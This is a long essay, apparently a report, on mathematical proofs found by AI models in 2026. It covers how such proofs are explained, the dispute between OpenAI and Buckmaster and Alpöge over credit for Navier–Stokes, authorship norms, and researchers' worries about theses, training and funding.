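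Models could write the explanations too, and already write parts of many. They are cheap to use and can write one version for specialists and another for undergraduates. OpenAI's unreadable first version is only weak evidence against leaving the job to them, because a model that has just found a proof may explain it better if asked to teach. The harder problem is checking the explanations, because Lean can't confirm that a paragraph about why a proof works is right. A model can write a convincing paragraph that gives the wrong reason, and a reader who relies on it will expect the method to work where it doesn't.

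Academics are the best judges of such a paragraph, but they have little to gain from writing it. Hiring and promotion depend mostly on new theorems and much less on explanations of existing proofs. ETH was an exception because it was so famous, and because a simple enough proof is itself a new result. Mazor and Pass were able to write theirs up as a research paper. Someone who explains the proof of a minor conjecture from the October release, without finding a new proof, may have nothing that a hiring committee would count.

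Theoretical computer science already has a partial remedy in the Symposium on Simplicity in Algorithms, which publishes simpler algorithms and proofs for known results. Erik Demaine, Timothy Gomez and Markus Hecher, who also worked on the replacement for ETH, published a paper there in 2026 with a fourth researcher. It simplifies a translation the four had presented the year before. Other fields could start similar venues, and hiring committees could give a good exposition of an AI proof the same credit as a symposium paper.

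For now, the most sensible arrangement is for the company to pay for a readable paper, drafted largely by a model, and for academics to decide what the simplest useful version is. Famous results will attract volunteers anyway, so money for exposition, such as the Simons Foundation's, would do more good on less famous ones. Hexagon's label for how much of a paper people understand could help to find those.

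## Who should get the credit for a proof found by AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic proved the same theorem, and neither company's paper names a person as an author, although people at both companies worked on the text. Anthropic's paper lists Claude as its only author, according to the Chinese news report *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI's paper lists only "OPENAI", according to *ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post by a language model.

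Pearl reports that OpenAI also says it does not "seek academic credit for the discoveries produced by our internal models". But that doesn't settle who should get it. Academic credit establishes who proved a theorem first and who is responsible for mistakes, and hiring committees and prize juries use it to reward people. Authors also owe credit to the earlier work they relied on.

When a person finds a proof, the author list and the references record nearly all of the credit. In the disproof of ETH, models found the proofs, the companies control the files, and outsiders wrote the versions that most people read, so no single name covers all three roles.

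There is no settled convention yet for crediting proofs found by AI. Smithsonian Magazine wrote that an OpenAI model "found" a solution to Erdős's problem, and in the next sentence that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, "used" one of the company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Researchers are no more consistent. GPT-6 Astra supplied the main construction for counting groups of six mutual acquaintances, but people wrote that up as their own paper. Claude is the sole author of the ETH paper, although Anthropic's researchers improved its presentation. A researcher needs publications to get a job, while Anthropic benefits more from showing what Claude can do alone.

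### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The most bitter argument about credit began seven weeks before the ETH release and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Solving any one of the official problem's four versions is enough. Versions A and B require a proof that blow-ups never happen, while C and D require an example of one and allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

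Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups with forces that were not smooth. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University built on their work, with much help from language models, including OpenAI's. In a later public statement, Buckmaster described the collaboration as personal, with no official involvement by either man's employer. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. A week later they had verified the proof in Lean and were starting to turn it into a version people could read. They had also quietly chosen the same route to Navier–Stokes.

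OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. They had just begun training an unusually strong model, so they tried it on all the open ones. They gave the different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents, which are copies of the model that work together.

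Nearly 100 agents first found a blow-up for the Euler equations without outside force, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents found a Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force, which settles versions C and D.

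By then Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI, because a rumour was spreading and Alpöge had received tips that someone had told the company about their progress. They spoke on 6 September. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that it had simply given its model the problem statement. He says he learned during the call that a whole team had been involved, that they had tried easier problems first, and that even the prompt they showed him had come from Codex. OpenAI's published account also describes a good deal of human steering.

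OpenAI says it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It offered to publish at the same time and to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster describes two less generous proposals. Under one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem.

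Buckmaster says that one of the researchers on the call twice asked to leave Alpöge out as an author and complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster refused both proposals and said he would go public if OpenAI went ahead. He says the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", which Live Science used in its headline.

OpenAI's post does not mention a proposal to leave Alpöge out. Scientific American reports that the company denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of their papers and called the Euler one "AI slop". He said they had wanted to spend weeks rewriting it, but outside pressure left them no time.

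### How much did OpenAI owe to Buckmaster and Alpöge?

The choice of a smooth force is weak evidence that OpenAI knew about the private work. Buckmaster was suspicious as soon as he heard the word "forced", because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying a smooth force and did not think a model would choose that direction within days from the problem statement alone. But versions C and D of the official problem allow a smooth force, and OpenAI says it assigned them to their own groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have had access to the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

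The rumour helped OpenAI, as the company acknowledges. Someone who hears that a problem has just been solved has a much better reason to spend money on it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", and Live Science reports their estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Mathematicians have no convention for citing a rumour, but a sentence in the paper would be enough to credit it.

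It is harder to find out whether the two men's conversations with OpenAI's products influenced the model. Buckmaster had put all their drafts into Codex. He says he asked whether the model had been trained on these sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

OpenAI says in its post that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. It also says that the proofs differ significantly, as do the Euler results, only one of which uses an outside force. Buckmaster stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone.

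The dates allow for the possibility that the pair's drafts influenced the new model through training. The pair had their Euler proof by 15 August, and OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. The differences between the proofs make copying unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a hint, because a model could learn which strategy is promising without reproducing any of the text. OpenAI could search its training data for distinctive formulas from the drafts, which would remain even if the user's name had been removed. An outsider whom both sides trust could supervise the search. If it found nothing, there would be little reason left to suspect such an influence.

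The offer of authorship is troubling even if OpenAI's motives were good. Buckmaster had not seen the proof, so his name on the paper would have been part of a deal about timing, not a record of his work. If his account is right, OpenAI also wanted to exclude Alpöge because of his employer, which has nothing to do with his contribution. A company that wants no academic credit for itself can still have a lot of power over who gets it. Pearl makes a similar point about October, comparing OpenAI's plan, if taken to extremes, to the warlord in *Mad Max: Fury Road* who doles out water to his thirsty subjects.

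The two sides also treated earlier work differently. Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea of the programme and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. OpenAI's announcement covers the history of the problem from Navier and Stokes to Jean Leray in 1934, but does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI said it will not claim the Clay prize, but did not say whose ideas the solution built on. By contrast, Grigori Perelman, who solved the only earlier Clay problem, drew attention to Richard Hamilton's work when he turned down the million dollars in 2010, partly because he thought Hamilton's contribution was as great as his own.

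### Anthropic's "Claude-led" discovery in biology

Anthropic had its own dispute two weeks later. On 23 September it announced that Claude had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* explains that 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before and that it resembled the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique.

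One biologist objected in a widely shared post that finding strange genes next to repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Critics also pointed to earlier research. The argument was still in the news on 8 October (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*).

The ETH papers are easier to judge than the DNA pattern, because a correct proof is enough to show that ETH is false. Once a DNA pattern has been found, somebody still has to find out what the enzyme does and whether it is useful, and in Anthropic's laboratory people carry out the experiments. The search may well have been valuable, but if Anthropic had called the pattern a promising candidate, it could have credited Claude for finding it without implying that Claude had done the later work.

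### Can a model or a company be an author?

Most publishers would not accept Claude as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, barred chatbots from authorship in 2023 and kept the rule in its 2025 recommendations. The preprint server arXiv told authors the same in 2023. The main argument for these rules is that a program can't take responsibility for a paper. By contrast, Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI as first author and asked the human co-authors to state how much of each stage the AI had done.

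Responsibility matters less in mathematics than in medicine, where a wrong paper can harm patients and someone must be able to produce the original records. Nobody needs to vouch for steps that Lean has checked, but the definitions, the printed text and the citations may still need correcting. Claude could probably write a correction within minutes, but Anthropic decides whether to publish it. The title page should therefore also name Anthropic as responsible for the paper.

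Crediting the proof to "Claude" is also imprecise, because the name covers many models. The one that found the proof is an internal research model that outsiders can't use. A version name and a date would be more informative.

OpenAI's choice to put the company's name on the title page works better for dealing with errors. The quick withdrawals and repairs in October show that a company can take responsibility for mathematics. But the title page leaves out the people who chose the problems, wrote the prompts and checked the results. If they later apply for a university job, they will have to explain what they did on a paper that doesn't mention them.

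Mathematicians have used collective names before. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help prove a theorem in the comments on his blog, and the resulting papers appeared under the pseudonym D. H. J. Polymath. Readers could see who had contributed what in the comments. OpenAI could provide much of the same information by adding a page that lists its staff and their tasks.

When a proof is published without an author, nobody has a duty to fix it or to add a citation owed to someone else, though the proof can be just as true. Leaving off the author might seem more honest because no person wrote the proof, and OpenAI's description of its manuscripts as raw research data fits that view. But scientists who publish data normally say who collected it, so that users know whom to ask.

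| Proposal | Who was first | Responsibility for errors | Careers | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI signs | A model, though often not which one | Unclear unless the company is named too | No person benefits | No change |
| The company signs | Clear | The company | Staff benefit only if it names them | Critics know whom to contact |
| Nobody signs | Only the date of the file | Nobody | Nobody benefits | Nobody has to add missing citations |
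| Those who explain or verify it sign | Misleading if theirs is the only paper | People who have studied the proof | They benefit | Specialists can often see what is missing |
| The company discloses prompts, compute and sources | Helps to test claims of independence | Helps readers trace a mistake | Shows what the staff did | Covers what the model looked up, but not its training |

### Should the people who explain a proof sign it?

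The medical editors' rules require an author to have made a substantial contribution to the work, which can include interpreting its data. An author must also help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept responsibility for it. The model does not meet the last two conditions, but the academics who interpret OpenAI's manuscripts meet all of them if those manuscripts really are raw data.

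Mathematicians would probably not accept this, because they treat finding a proof as the main achievement. They also usually list authors alphabetically, so the order of the names doesn't show who did what. If O'Donnell had added his name to OpenAI's paper, a reader in ten years might think he had helped to disprove ETH, when he had actually found a simpler proof of the result.

Separate papers avoid this problem, and people have mostly chosen them without any rule requiring it. In May, OpenAI signed the unit distance proof and nine mathematicians signed a companion paper. Anthropic did something similar in August, after asking a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6%. November's proof of the full hypothesis has since raised this to 100%. Claude wrote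 a paper on its result, and two Anthropic mathematicians, who had studied and validated it, wrote a separate, shorter note for experts.

After OpenAI released its disproof of ETH, Shiva Kintali of Nvidia cut the proof to 22 pages. 凤凰网 reports that he added worked examples so that others could follow the argument. His name is on the shorter version, so readers can see what he contributed.

Verification is harder to reward in this way. Someone who spends a week comparing a formal statement with a paper and finds no mistake has done useful work but no new mathematics to publish. A short signed report, attached permanently to the original paper, would give that person something to show a hiring committee. The next reader could also use it to see what someone has already checked.

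Readers of a proof sometimes notice consequences that its publisher missed. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes a paper that OpenAI posted on 24 November about the fastest possible way to multiply matrices. On the way to its main result, the model proved that the number of logical operations a circuit needs to decide whether n items are all different grows at least as fast as n times a power of log n. Earlier lower bounds for circuits on problems of this kind had only been proportional to n. Two outside mathematicians who read the proof noticed that this settled a question from the 1970s, which nobody at OpenAI had realised.

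The model had proved the bound, so priority for the theorem belongs to OpenAI's paper. But until those two readers pointed it out, researchers who needed the bound had no way of knowing it existed. Mathematicians already have a way to credit this kind of contribution. A reader who sees that a lemma in someone else's paper solves an open problem publishes a short note, and later papers cite both the note and the original paper. Such notes could become much more common now that there are hundreds of AI manuscripts that few people have read closely. Journals should be willing to publish them even when they contain only a page of new mathematics.

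Who gets to write these papers depends partly on who sees a proof first. Pearl quotes OpenAI's admission that picking shepherds "shapes who gets involved first". Hermes relays a report that AGMAI, an advisory group on mathematics and AI, had advised companies against giving chosen experts early access, because it is unequal and lets a company borrow the experts' reputations. Publishing the ETH proof immediately removed most of the inequality, but the problem of borrowed reputations remained, since the examiners' names appeared in connection with a paper they had not yet assessed.

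According to Hermes, the examiners' letter asking the field to discuss norms also raised the worry that credit would go to whoever has the fastest tools rather than whoever understands a result best. The cost of the October proof makes this worry more serious. The Navier–Stokes effort cost $15 million for about 130 billion output tokens, or about $115 per million. At that rate, the 14 million output tokens Anthropic reports for its ETH algorithm would cost about $1,600. The comparison is rough, and the 14 million may leave out failed attempts. Still, many academics could afford $1,600 but could not get access to the model, so priority for such results may depend less on talent or money than on where someone works.

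### Recording dates and debts

Buckmaster and Alpöge were in a race because mathematicians usually decide priority by the date of publication. They had a proof in Lean on 22 August but risked losing the credit if they spent September writing it up. In the ETH case, both companies say that a model found an algorithm on 16 October, but readers have to trust the companies about the date.

Scientists have long had a way to show that they found a result first without revealing it. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler a scrambled sentence about Saturn, and he revealed the solution months later. A researcher today can run a standard program that turns the file containing a proof into a short string of characters, and post only the string, which doesn't reveal the proof. When the researcher publishes the file, anyone can run the program on it and confirm that it gives the same string. Buckmaster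 and Alpöge could have done this in August and then taken the weeks they wanted.

A posted string shows that someone had a file by a certain date, but not that they found the proof independently. Companies could also abuse the method by posting strings for thousands of proofs and keeping the proofs secret while other people worked on problems that were already solved. A deadline would prevent most of this abuse. If the author doesn't publish within, say, three months, the early date should no longer count.

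Disclosing how a model worked would help readers judge its independence. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes post discloses more than most, including the number of agents, how long they took, how many tokens they used and the main points at which people stepped in. The October release was less open, and Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling its compressed summaries of the model's attempts "reasoning traces".

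Companies could easily go further by publishing a list of the papers that the successful agents opened. OpenAI says it monitored its agents throughout the Navier–Stokes effort, so it may already have the records. A specialist could then check whether the agents had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and whether the final paper cites them properly. Such a list would also have helped in August, when Scientific American reported accusations of research misconduct and OpenAI appealed to the standards for human mathematicians. OpenAI should aim higher than those standards, because a model can search far more of the literature than a person can, and the search takes little compute compared with the attempt to find a proof.

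A reading list cannot show what a model learned in training. Mathematicians can't remember where every idea came from either, and nobody expects a paper to cite its author's old textbooks. But a person usually knows which few papers suggested the approach and can answer questions about them. If a model answers such questions, nobody can be sure that its answers describe what happened. For specific ideas, the best available remedy is for specialists to read the proof, identify its closest predecessors and have the company add them. The examiners could do this for the ETH disproof.

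More of the credit belongs to everyone whose papers went into the training data, and no list of references could name them all. A company can give something back by publishing its results openly and by paying for the archives, journals and people that mathematics depends on. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contributions to the Simons Foundation's $15 million effort are a start, but the whole $15 million is only what OpenAI says a customer would have paid for one proof.

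## What do researchers fear for themselves and their students?

Many researchers have jobs because universities pay people to prove theorems, and models can now do much of that work. This affects more people than disputes over the credit for famous proofs do. On 30 October, four days after the disproof of ETH, news sites carried AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), a report on how scientists felt about "AI roiling life's work". The disproof was a shock because most researchers had believed ETH. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped to propose it, used the word himself.

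People often run their worries about AI and mathematics together, but they are making at least four separate claims:

- **Meaning:** proving theorems will stop feeling worthwhile once nobody needs people to do it.
- **Thesis problems:** models will solve the questions that doctoral students are working on.
- **Training:** students will not become good researchers without the routine problems that used to teach them.
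- **Funding:** governments and foundations will stop paying for people to do research.

Any of these fears can come true without the others. A student may lose a thesis problem but find a better one, or have a generous grant but still learn less than students used to.

### How the mood changed between July and October

Many mathematicians were delighted in July when Levent Alpöge announced that a Claude model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune (2026) that it was "a great time to be alive". Others had verified the result by the time he woke the next morning, and by lunch his department was talking about nothing else.

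In early August, after OpenAI published ten results at once, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this would be the last year of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science in the style people knew. A reader asked what he advised his students. By 15 September, a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026) admitted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he no longer had any idea what to tell them about careers. His 13-year-old daughter had joked that she had about two weeks left to become a mathematician.

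Aaronson calls his view an updated version of the sceptical position of 2006. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI solved one of the Clay problems. AI has now solved one, and he objects to people who respond by choosing a harder test. This is a good argument that AI can do research mathematics, but we can't use it to predict how many mathematicians universities will employ.

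Also in September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote an open letter asking its president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI "emergency". Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed it. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) quotes the signatories' "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". They wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research.

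The 500 mathematicians who signed were mainly concerned for humanity and civilisation, after AI executives had themselves warned of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how many mathematicians fear for their jobs. A professor with a permanent post could sign out of concern for humanity alone, while a doctoral student who thinks the extinction warnings are overblown might refuse to sign and still be very worried about finding work.

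The Royal Society held a meeting on mathematics in the age of AI on 29 October, three days after the ETH release. About 300 people attended at its London headquarters, some of them standing, and another 700 took part online. The conveners, Ben Green and Jon Keating of the University of Oxford, wanted to find a "constructive path" forward. Luckhurst describes the mood as focused and not entirely gloomy, and says there was technical discussion of number theory, but wonders whether a conference was what the signatories had in mind. The attendance is better evidence of interest than of fear, since people eager to use the new models had as much reason to go as people worried about them.

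Proofs and Prompts began the best collection of individual reactions two days after OpenAI released 722 papers. Tim Santens wrote there that he had thought the weak form of the Riemann hypothesis was "complete science fiction", and that mathematics as a research discipline would have to change massively. The hosts asked contributors to sign their names without an employer or career stage, to make clear that everyone was in this together. That was kind, but it means readers can't easily compare the professors' reactions with those of students, who have much more to lose.

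### Does mathematics need to be useful to be worth doing?

Aaronson does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. If he does prove one, he writes, it will be for enjoyment or edification. Many researchers would find that change sad even if they kept their salaries, because they chose the work to discover things nobody knew.

Aaronson's August post also contains some evidence that people can enjoy mathematics without being needed. He had just been teaching theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds at a summer camp, with pencils, paper and whiteboards. The children know that AI can already solve nearly all the camp's puzzles better than any person, but they called out answers anyway. Aaronson asks himself whether he would even want a solution to P versus NP if it meant the end of mathematics as something people pass on to curious children.

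Unlike children at a camp, professional mathematicians need someone to employ them, so the future of the profession depends partly on whether those who pay for mathematics want only theorems. One of Aaronson's readers suggested that mathematicians might follow painters after the invention of the camera and concentrate on beauty. Painters kept working because some buyers wanted pictures that a camera could not make. Another reader, who signs as anton, wondered whether this was how British coal miners had felt, and thought it must be awful to be graduating in pure mathematics now. Miners had no similar protection, because their customers wanted only the coal.

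David Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a remark by the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the product of mathematics was "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems. The theorem Bessis considers his best came to him on the morning of his last invited conference talk, and he added it to his final slide as an informal remark. He never published a proof because he had already left academia to start a company. His listeners may have learned something valuable from the slide, but a hiring committee that counted his published theorems would have missed it.

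Researchers have also lost some confidence in their own judgement. On 1 November the Computational Complexity blog published a note on why people believe certain problems are hard. Its author had written it about two years earlier and posted it because it was now out of date. One of the problems is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. One method takes about n^2 steps for a list of n numbers, and the conjecture was that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The author's reasons for believing this were that many people had looked for a faster method and that, in his opinion, none existed. He wished he had a stronger reason, such as the argument for P ≠ NP that a fast algorithm for one famous problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of others.

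Many people had tried and failed to disprove ETH, which gave it plenty of support. Since the disproof, 27 years of failed attempts by people are still evidence, but weaker evidence than before. Supervisors rely on the same reasoning when they tell a student which problems are hopeless and which are worth three years of work.

### What happens to thesis problems?

A good thesis problem is open, interesting and easy enough for a beginner to solve in a few years. The main risk used to be that another research group would solve it first. Now an AI company may solve it without knowing that a student is working on it.

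OpenAI's October release allows a rough estimate of the risk that students will lose their thesis topics to a model. The model produced something publishable on about one in eleven of the problems it attempted. If it had attempted one problem from each of 20 doctoral students and succeeded equally often, about two of them would have lost their topics. The true risk could be higher, because thesis problems are usually easier than the famous ones that companies choose, or lower, because nobody is likely to run the model on most of them. The risk will grow as such models become cheaper and more people can use them.

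The models are also improving quickly. Fortune dates this to mid-2025, when models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which every problem has a known solution. In September 2026, Aaronson wrote that AI had solved Navier–Stokes and dozens of other longstanding open problems.

Supervisors rarely give beginners a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes, but students often work on special cases or partial results, and a full solution can settle many of these at once. For example, a student might have hoped in July to raise the share of zeros proven to behave as the Riemann hypothesis predicts. Claude did so in August, and the proof of the full hypothesis in November made the question pointless.

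The disproof of ETH left hundreds of papers to re-examine, and some of that work would make a decent thesis chapter. But Ryan O'Donnell had a simpler proof within two days, and other specialists had repaired many of the old theorems within weeks. A first-year doctoral student might need months just to learn the background. Unless supervisors reserve some of this work for students, experienced researchers with good models will usually do it first.

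Losing a problem also matters because a thesis is a qualification. In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* (2026), Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist who specialises in fast software, claims that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in mathematics within a few weeks. He wrote this two weeks before OpenAI released its 722 papers. Those papers make his claim about the results quite believable, since the model needed only about three hours of thinking for each.

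If he is right, a written thesis no longer shows that its author can do research. Universities can deal with this more easily than with the loss of problems, because most already examine doctoral candidates in person and could make that examination longer and harder. An examiner might ask the candidate to prove a lemma at the board, or to say which step fails if one assumption is dropped. This would take more of the examiners' time, but a candidate who had merely submitted a model's proof would struggle to answer such questions.

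### Can students learn from problems that AI has already solved?

The clearest complaint about training concerns one of the ten results that OpenAI published in August. The result is about the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. To compute it, one picks a number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible choices. For a 2 × 2 table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the permanent is ad + bc.

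OpenAI's model proved that the number of additions and multiplications this takes for an n × n table must grow at least as fast as n^2 log log n. A lower bound of n^2 was already known, since the table has n^2 entries. For a table with 1,000 rows, the new bound is about 3.3 million operations instead of one million, ignoring constant factors.

In a comment on Aaronson's blog, a reader called Robert explained why this annoyed him. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen developed a method in the 1980s that gives a stronger bound for other formulas, about 20 million operations for a million inputs. OpenAI's proof applies the same method to the permanent. Robert thought a specialist who set out to prove a bound would have tried this method first and reached a similar answer. He wrote that the field had learned no new idea, and that a project that would have been "a great training opportunity for a student"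 had gone to an AI company.

Aaronson asked why, in that case, the bound had been stuck at n^2 for decades when the permanent was so famous. Another reader, Tuque Offsets, thought applying the method was non-trivial but far from a breakthrough.

Robert describes an ideal student project, with a well-known question, an existing tool and an answer worth a short paper. Aaronson's reply suggests that such projects are harder to recognise in advance than they look afterwards, though it doesn't refute Robert's description. If specialists had seen this one as a good exercise, one of them would probably have given it to a student years ago.

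A doctoral student can still put OpenAI's paper away and try to prove the bound alone, and undergraduates already learn almost entirely from problems that other people have solved. But the student loses the publication and the experience of working on a problem when nobody knows the answer. That experience is an important part of learning research, because a researcher has to decide when to give up, and textbook exercises don't teach this because they always have a solution. A supervisor can't recreate it by hiding the published answer if the student can ask a model for hints at any time.

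This fear is hard to test because the effects of weaker training would take years to appear. The people who quickly explained the ETH disproof had learned on routine problems long before 2026. If today's students learn less, departments will notice when those students are due to replace them, perhaps in ten or fifteen years. By then models might be excellent tutors, and a student who uses one well could reach the frontier sooner than anyone did before. Nobody has yet followed a group of research students long enough to know whether they learn more or less.

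Some students may decide not to become mathematicians. Hugo Duminil-Copin warned that AI could discourage young scholars, IBTimes UK reported in October. If enough talented students choose other subjects, mathematics will lose researchers, however well training works for those who remain.

### Husfeldt's argument about funding

The most developed argument about money comes from the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt, in a talk called *The Collapse of the Proof Economy*. Lemire (2026), in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, summarises its model of how research funding works:

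1. A professor, Alice, describes a research programme that is both interesting and feasible.
2. A funder gives her money for, say, five years.
3. She spends most of it on people, mainly graduate students, who carry out the programme.
4. Their work produces new knowledge.

AI changes the third step. If Alice's plan is any good, it is also a very good prompt, so a model can carry it out and she no longer needs the students to get the results.

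Funders want feasible plans, so a good application explains in detail how the work will be done. But the more clearly Alice explains the work, the more easily a model can do it, and the weaker her case for hiring anyone.

Results from the model cost far less than results from a doctoral student. Suppose a student costs $60,000 a year, which is a guess, or $300,000 over five years. Leech and colleagues' higher estimate for the model's thinking in the October release was $1,000 per result. Even if each of the eleven attempts behind a publishable result cost that much, $300,000 would pay for about 27 publishable results. The estimate leaves out checking and writing up, but few students publish 27 papers. For now, academics cannot buy time on the unreleased model that produced those results, which protects students while the public models are weaker.

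A research plan can also stop making sense partway through. In September 2026, Alice could have proposed to prove a series of lower bounds that assume ETH. The programme would have looked feasible, and a model could have carried it out exactly as written, producing theorems with a false premise. Somebody has to notice when this happens, which is a good reason to keep paying Alice but doesn't give her a reason to hire five students.

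A better defence of the students is that funders also want trained people. Many people with doctorates in mathematics and computer science go on to work in companies, schools and government, and public funders pay for their education partly for that reason. If a grant is meant to produce trained people, a model that proves theorems does not replace the students. But their funding then depends on whether proving theorems is still good training, so anyone who shares Robert's fear about training has less reason to be confident about funding.

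### Lemire's replies

Lemire accepts Husfeldt's model but is much less sorry about it. He dates the present system to about the 1970s, when universities began to award many more graduate degrees. Setting aside the AI breakthrough, he thinks the system has done poorly compared with the period from 1880 to 1970.

Setting AI aside in that comparison is odd, because the system he criticises helped to produce AI. In 2012 two graduate students at the University of Toronto and their supervisor built AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI research. Researchers after 1970 also had to work on the problems their predecessors had failed to solve, so discoveries would probably have become harder even under a good system.

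Lemire predicts that more important discoveries will come from a single person using AI, and that smaller teams will outcompete larger ones. He also expects access to the best models to matter far more than having many well-paid students. He allows that the total number of human researchers could still rise if demand for research grows, but he thinks each project would then need a much larger scope.

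The work after the ETH disproof fits the prediction about small teams fairly well. O'Donnell, Kintali and Strassle each wrote their follow-ups alone, and Mazor and Pass wrote theirs as a pair. But theoretical computer scientists often worked alone or in pairs before AI, and people who want to publish within days have little time to assemble a team. Laboratory sciences would be a better test, because their large teams are needed to run experiments, which models can't yet do for them.

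His comparison with tractors is also gloomier than he makes it sound. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and about 2% in 2000, while farms produced far more food. The change took a century, and farmworkers' children and grandchildren found other, generally better-paid work. If research goes the same way, society may get many more discoveries from far fewer researchers. That could be good for nearly everyone except current doctoral students, who have perhaps five years to adapt.

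A day earlier, Lemire (2026) had argued in *Research is not being disrupted* that mathematicians have protested in the streets because universities misunderstand what research is. He defines research as being creative, trying new things, finding out what works and asking new questions. By that definition, a person with a powerful model can do more research than before.

This is encouraging for someone who already knows which questions are worth asking. It helps less with Husfeldt's problem, because the students in his model are paid to carry out someone else's plan. Much of this work was never research by Lemire's definition, but it is how they earned a living while they learned to ask their own questions.

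Lemire does think AI is disrupting academic publishing. He edits a well-established journal, and in *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* (2026) he points out that a paper used to take so much effort that a highly productive professor might write five solid ones a year. Committees could therefore treat a list of papers as evidence of ability and hard work. Once a model can write a respectable paper in an afternoon, the length of the list is very weak evidence of either.

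Doubt about whether a paper is a model's work hurts young researchers most. An established professor has a reputation based on work from before 2026, which nobody suspects a model of producing, but a new graduate has only recent papers. Committees that can't judge a candidate by those papers may rely more on the name of the university or a supervisor's letter, which would favour students who were already well connected. A long interview about the candidate's work would be fairer, as would a harder oral examination, because both test what the candidate understands.

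### When will admissions, hiring and grants show an effect?

Students have already begun to lose thesis problems, because models have solved hundreds of open questions, including some that students were working on. The loss of meaning is also real for people like Aaronson who report it, though nobody knows how common it is. The fears about training and funding are still predictions. Husfeldt and Lemire describe a plausible mechanism, but Lemire supports his forecasts with reasoning, not figures on grants or jobs.

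Such figures could hardly exist yet. American universities usually take applications for doctoral programmes around December and make most of their offers in the spring, so the first students to apply since the October releases will start in autumn 2027. Departments hire professors on a similar calendar. Grants take longer still. Alice's 2025 award runs until 2030, and she has probably already promised the money to her students.

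Funding cuts would therefore reach new applicants before current students. A funder that agreed with Husfeldt could approve fewer student positions in the next round of grants without cancelling anything, and a department might first notice this as a smaller incoming class. The class would also shrink if the government cut its science budget for unrelated reasons, or if applicants read the news in October and chose to study something else.

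## Does AI make human experts less valuable or more?

Those admissions and hiring figures will depend partly on what universities and funders think they still need experts for. Several people argued this autumn that society will need more experts as AI improves. In this argument, "valuable" can mean that people make better decisions with an expert's help, or that somebody is willing to pay her. The two don't always go together; volunteer firefighters, for example, are useful but unpaid.

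### Sahai's case for more mathematicians

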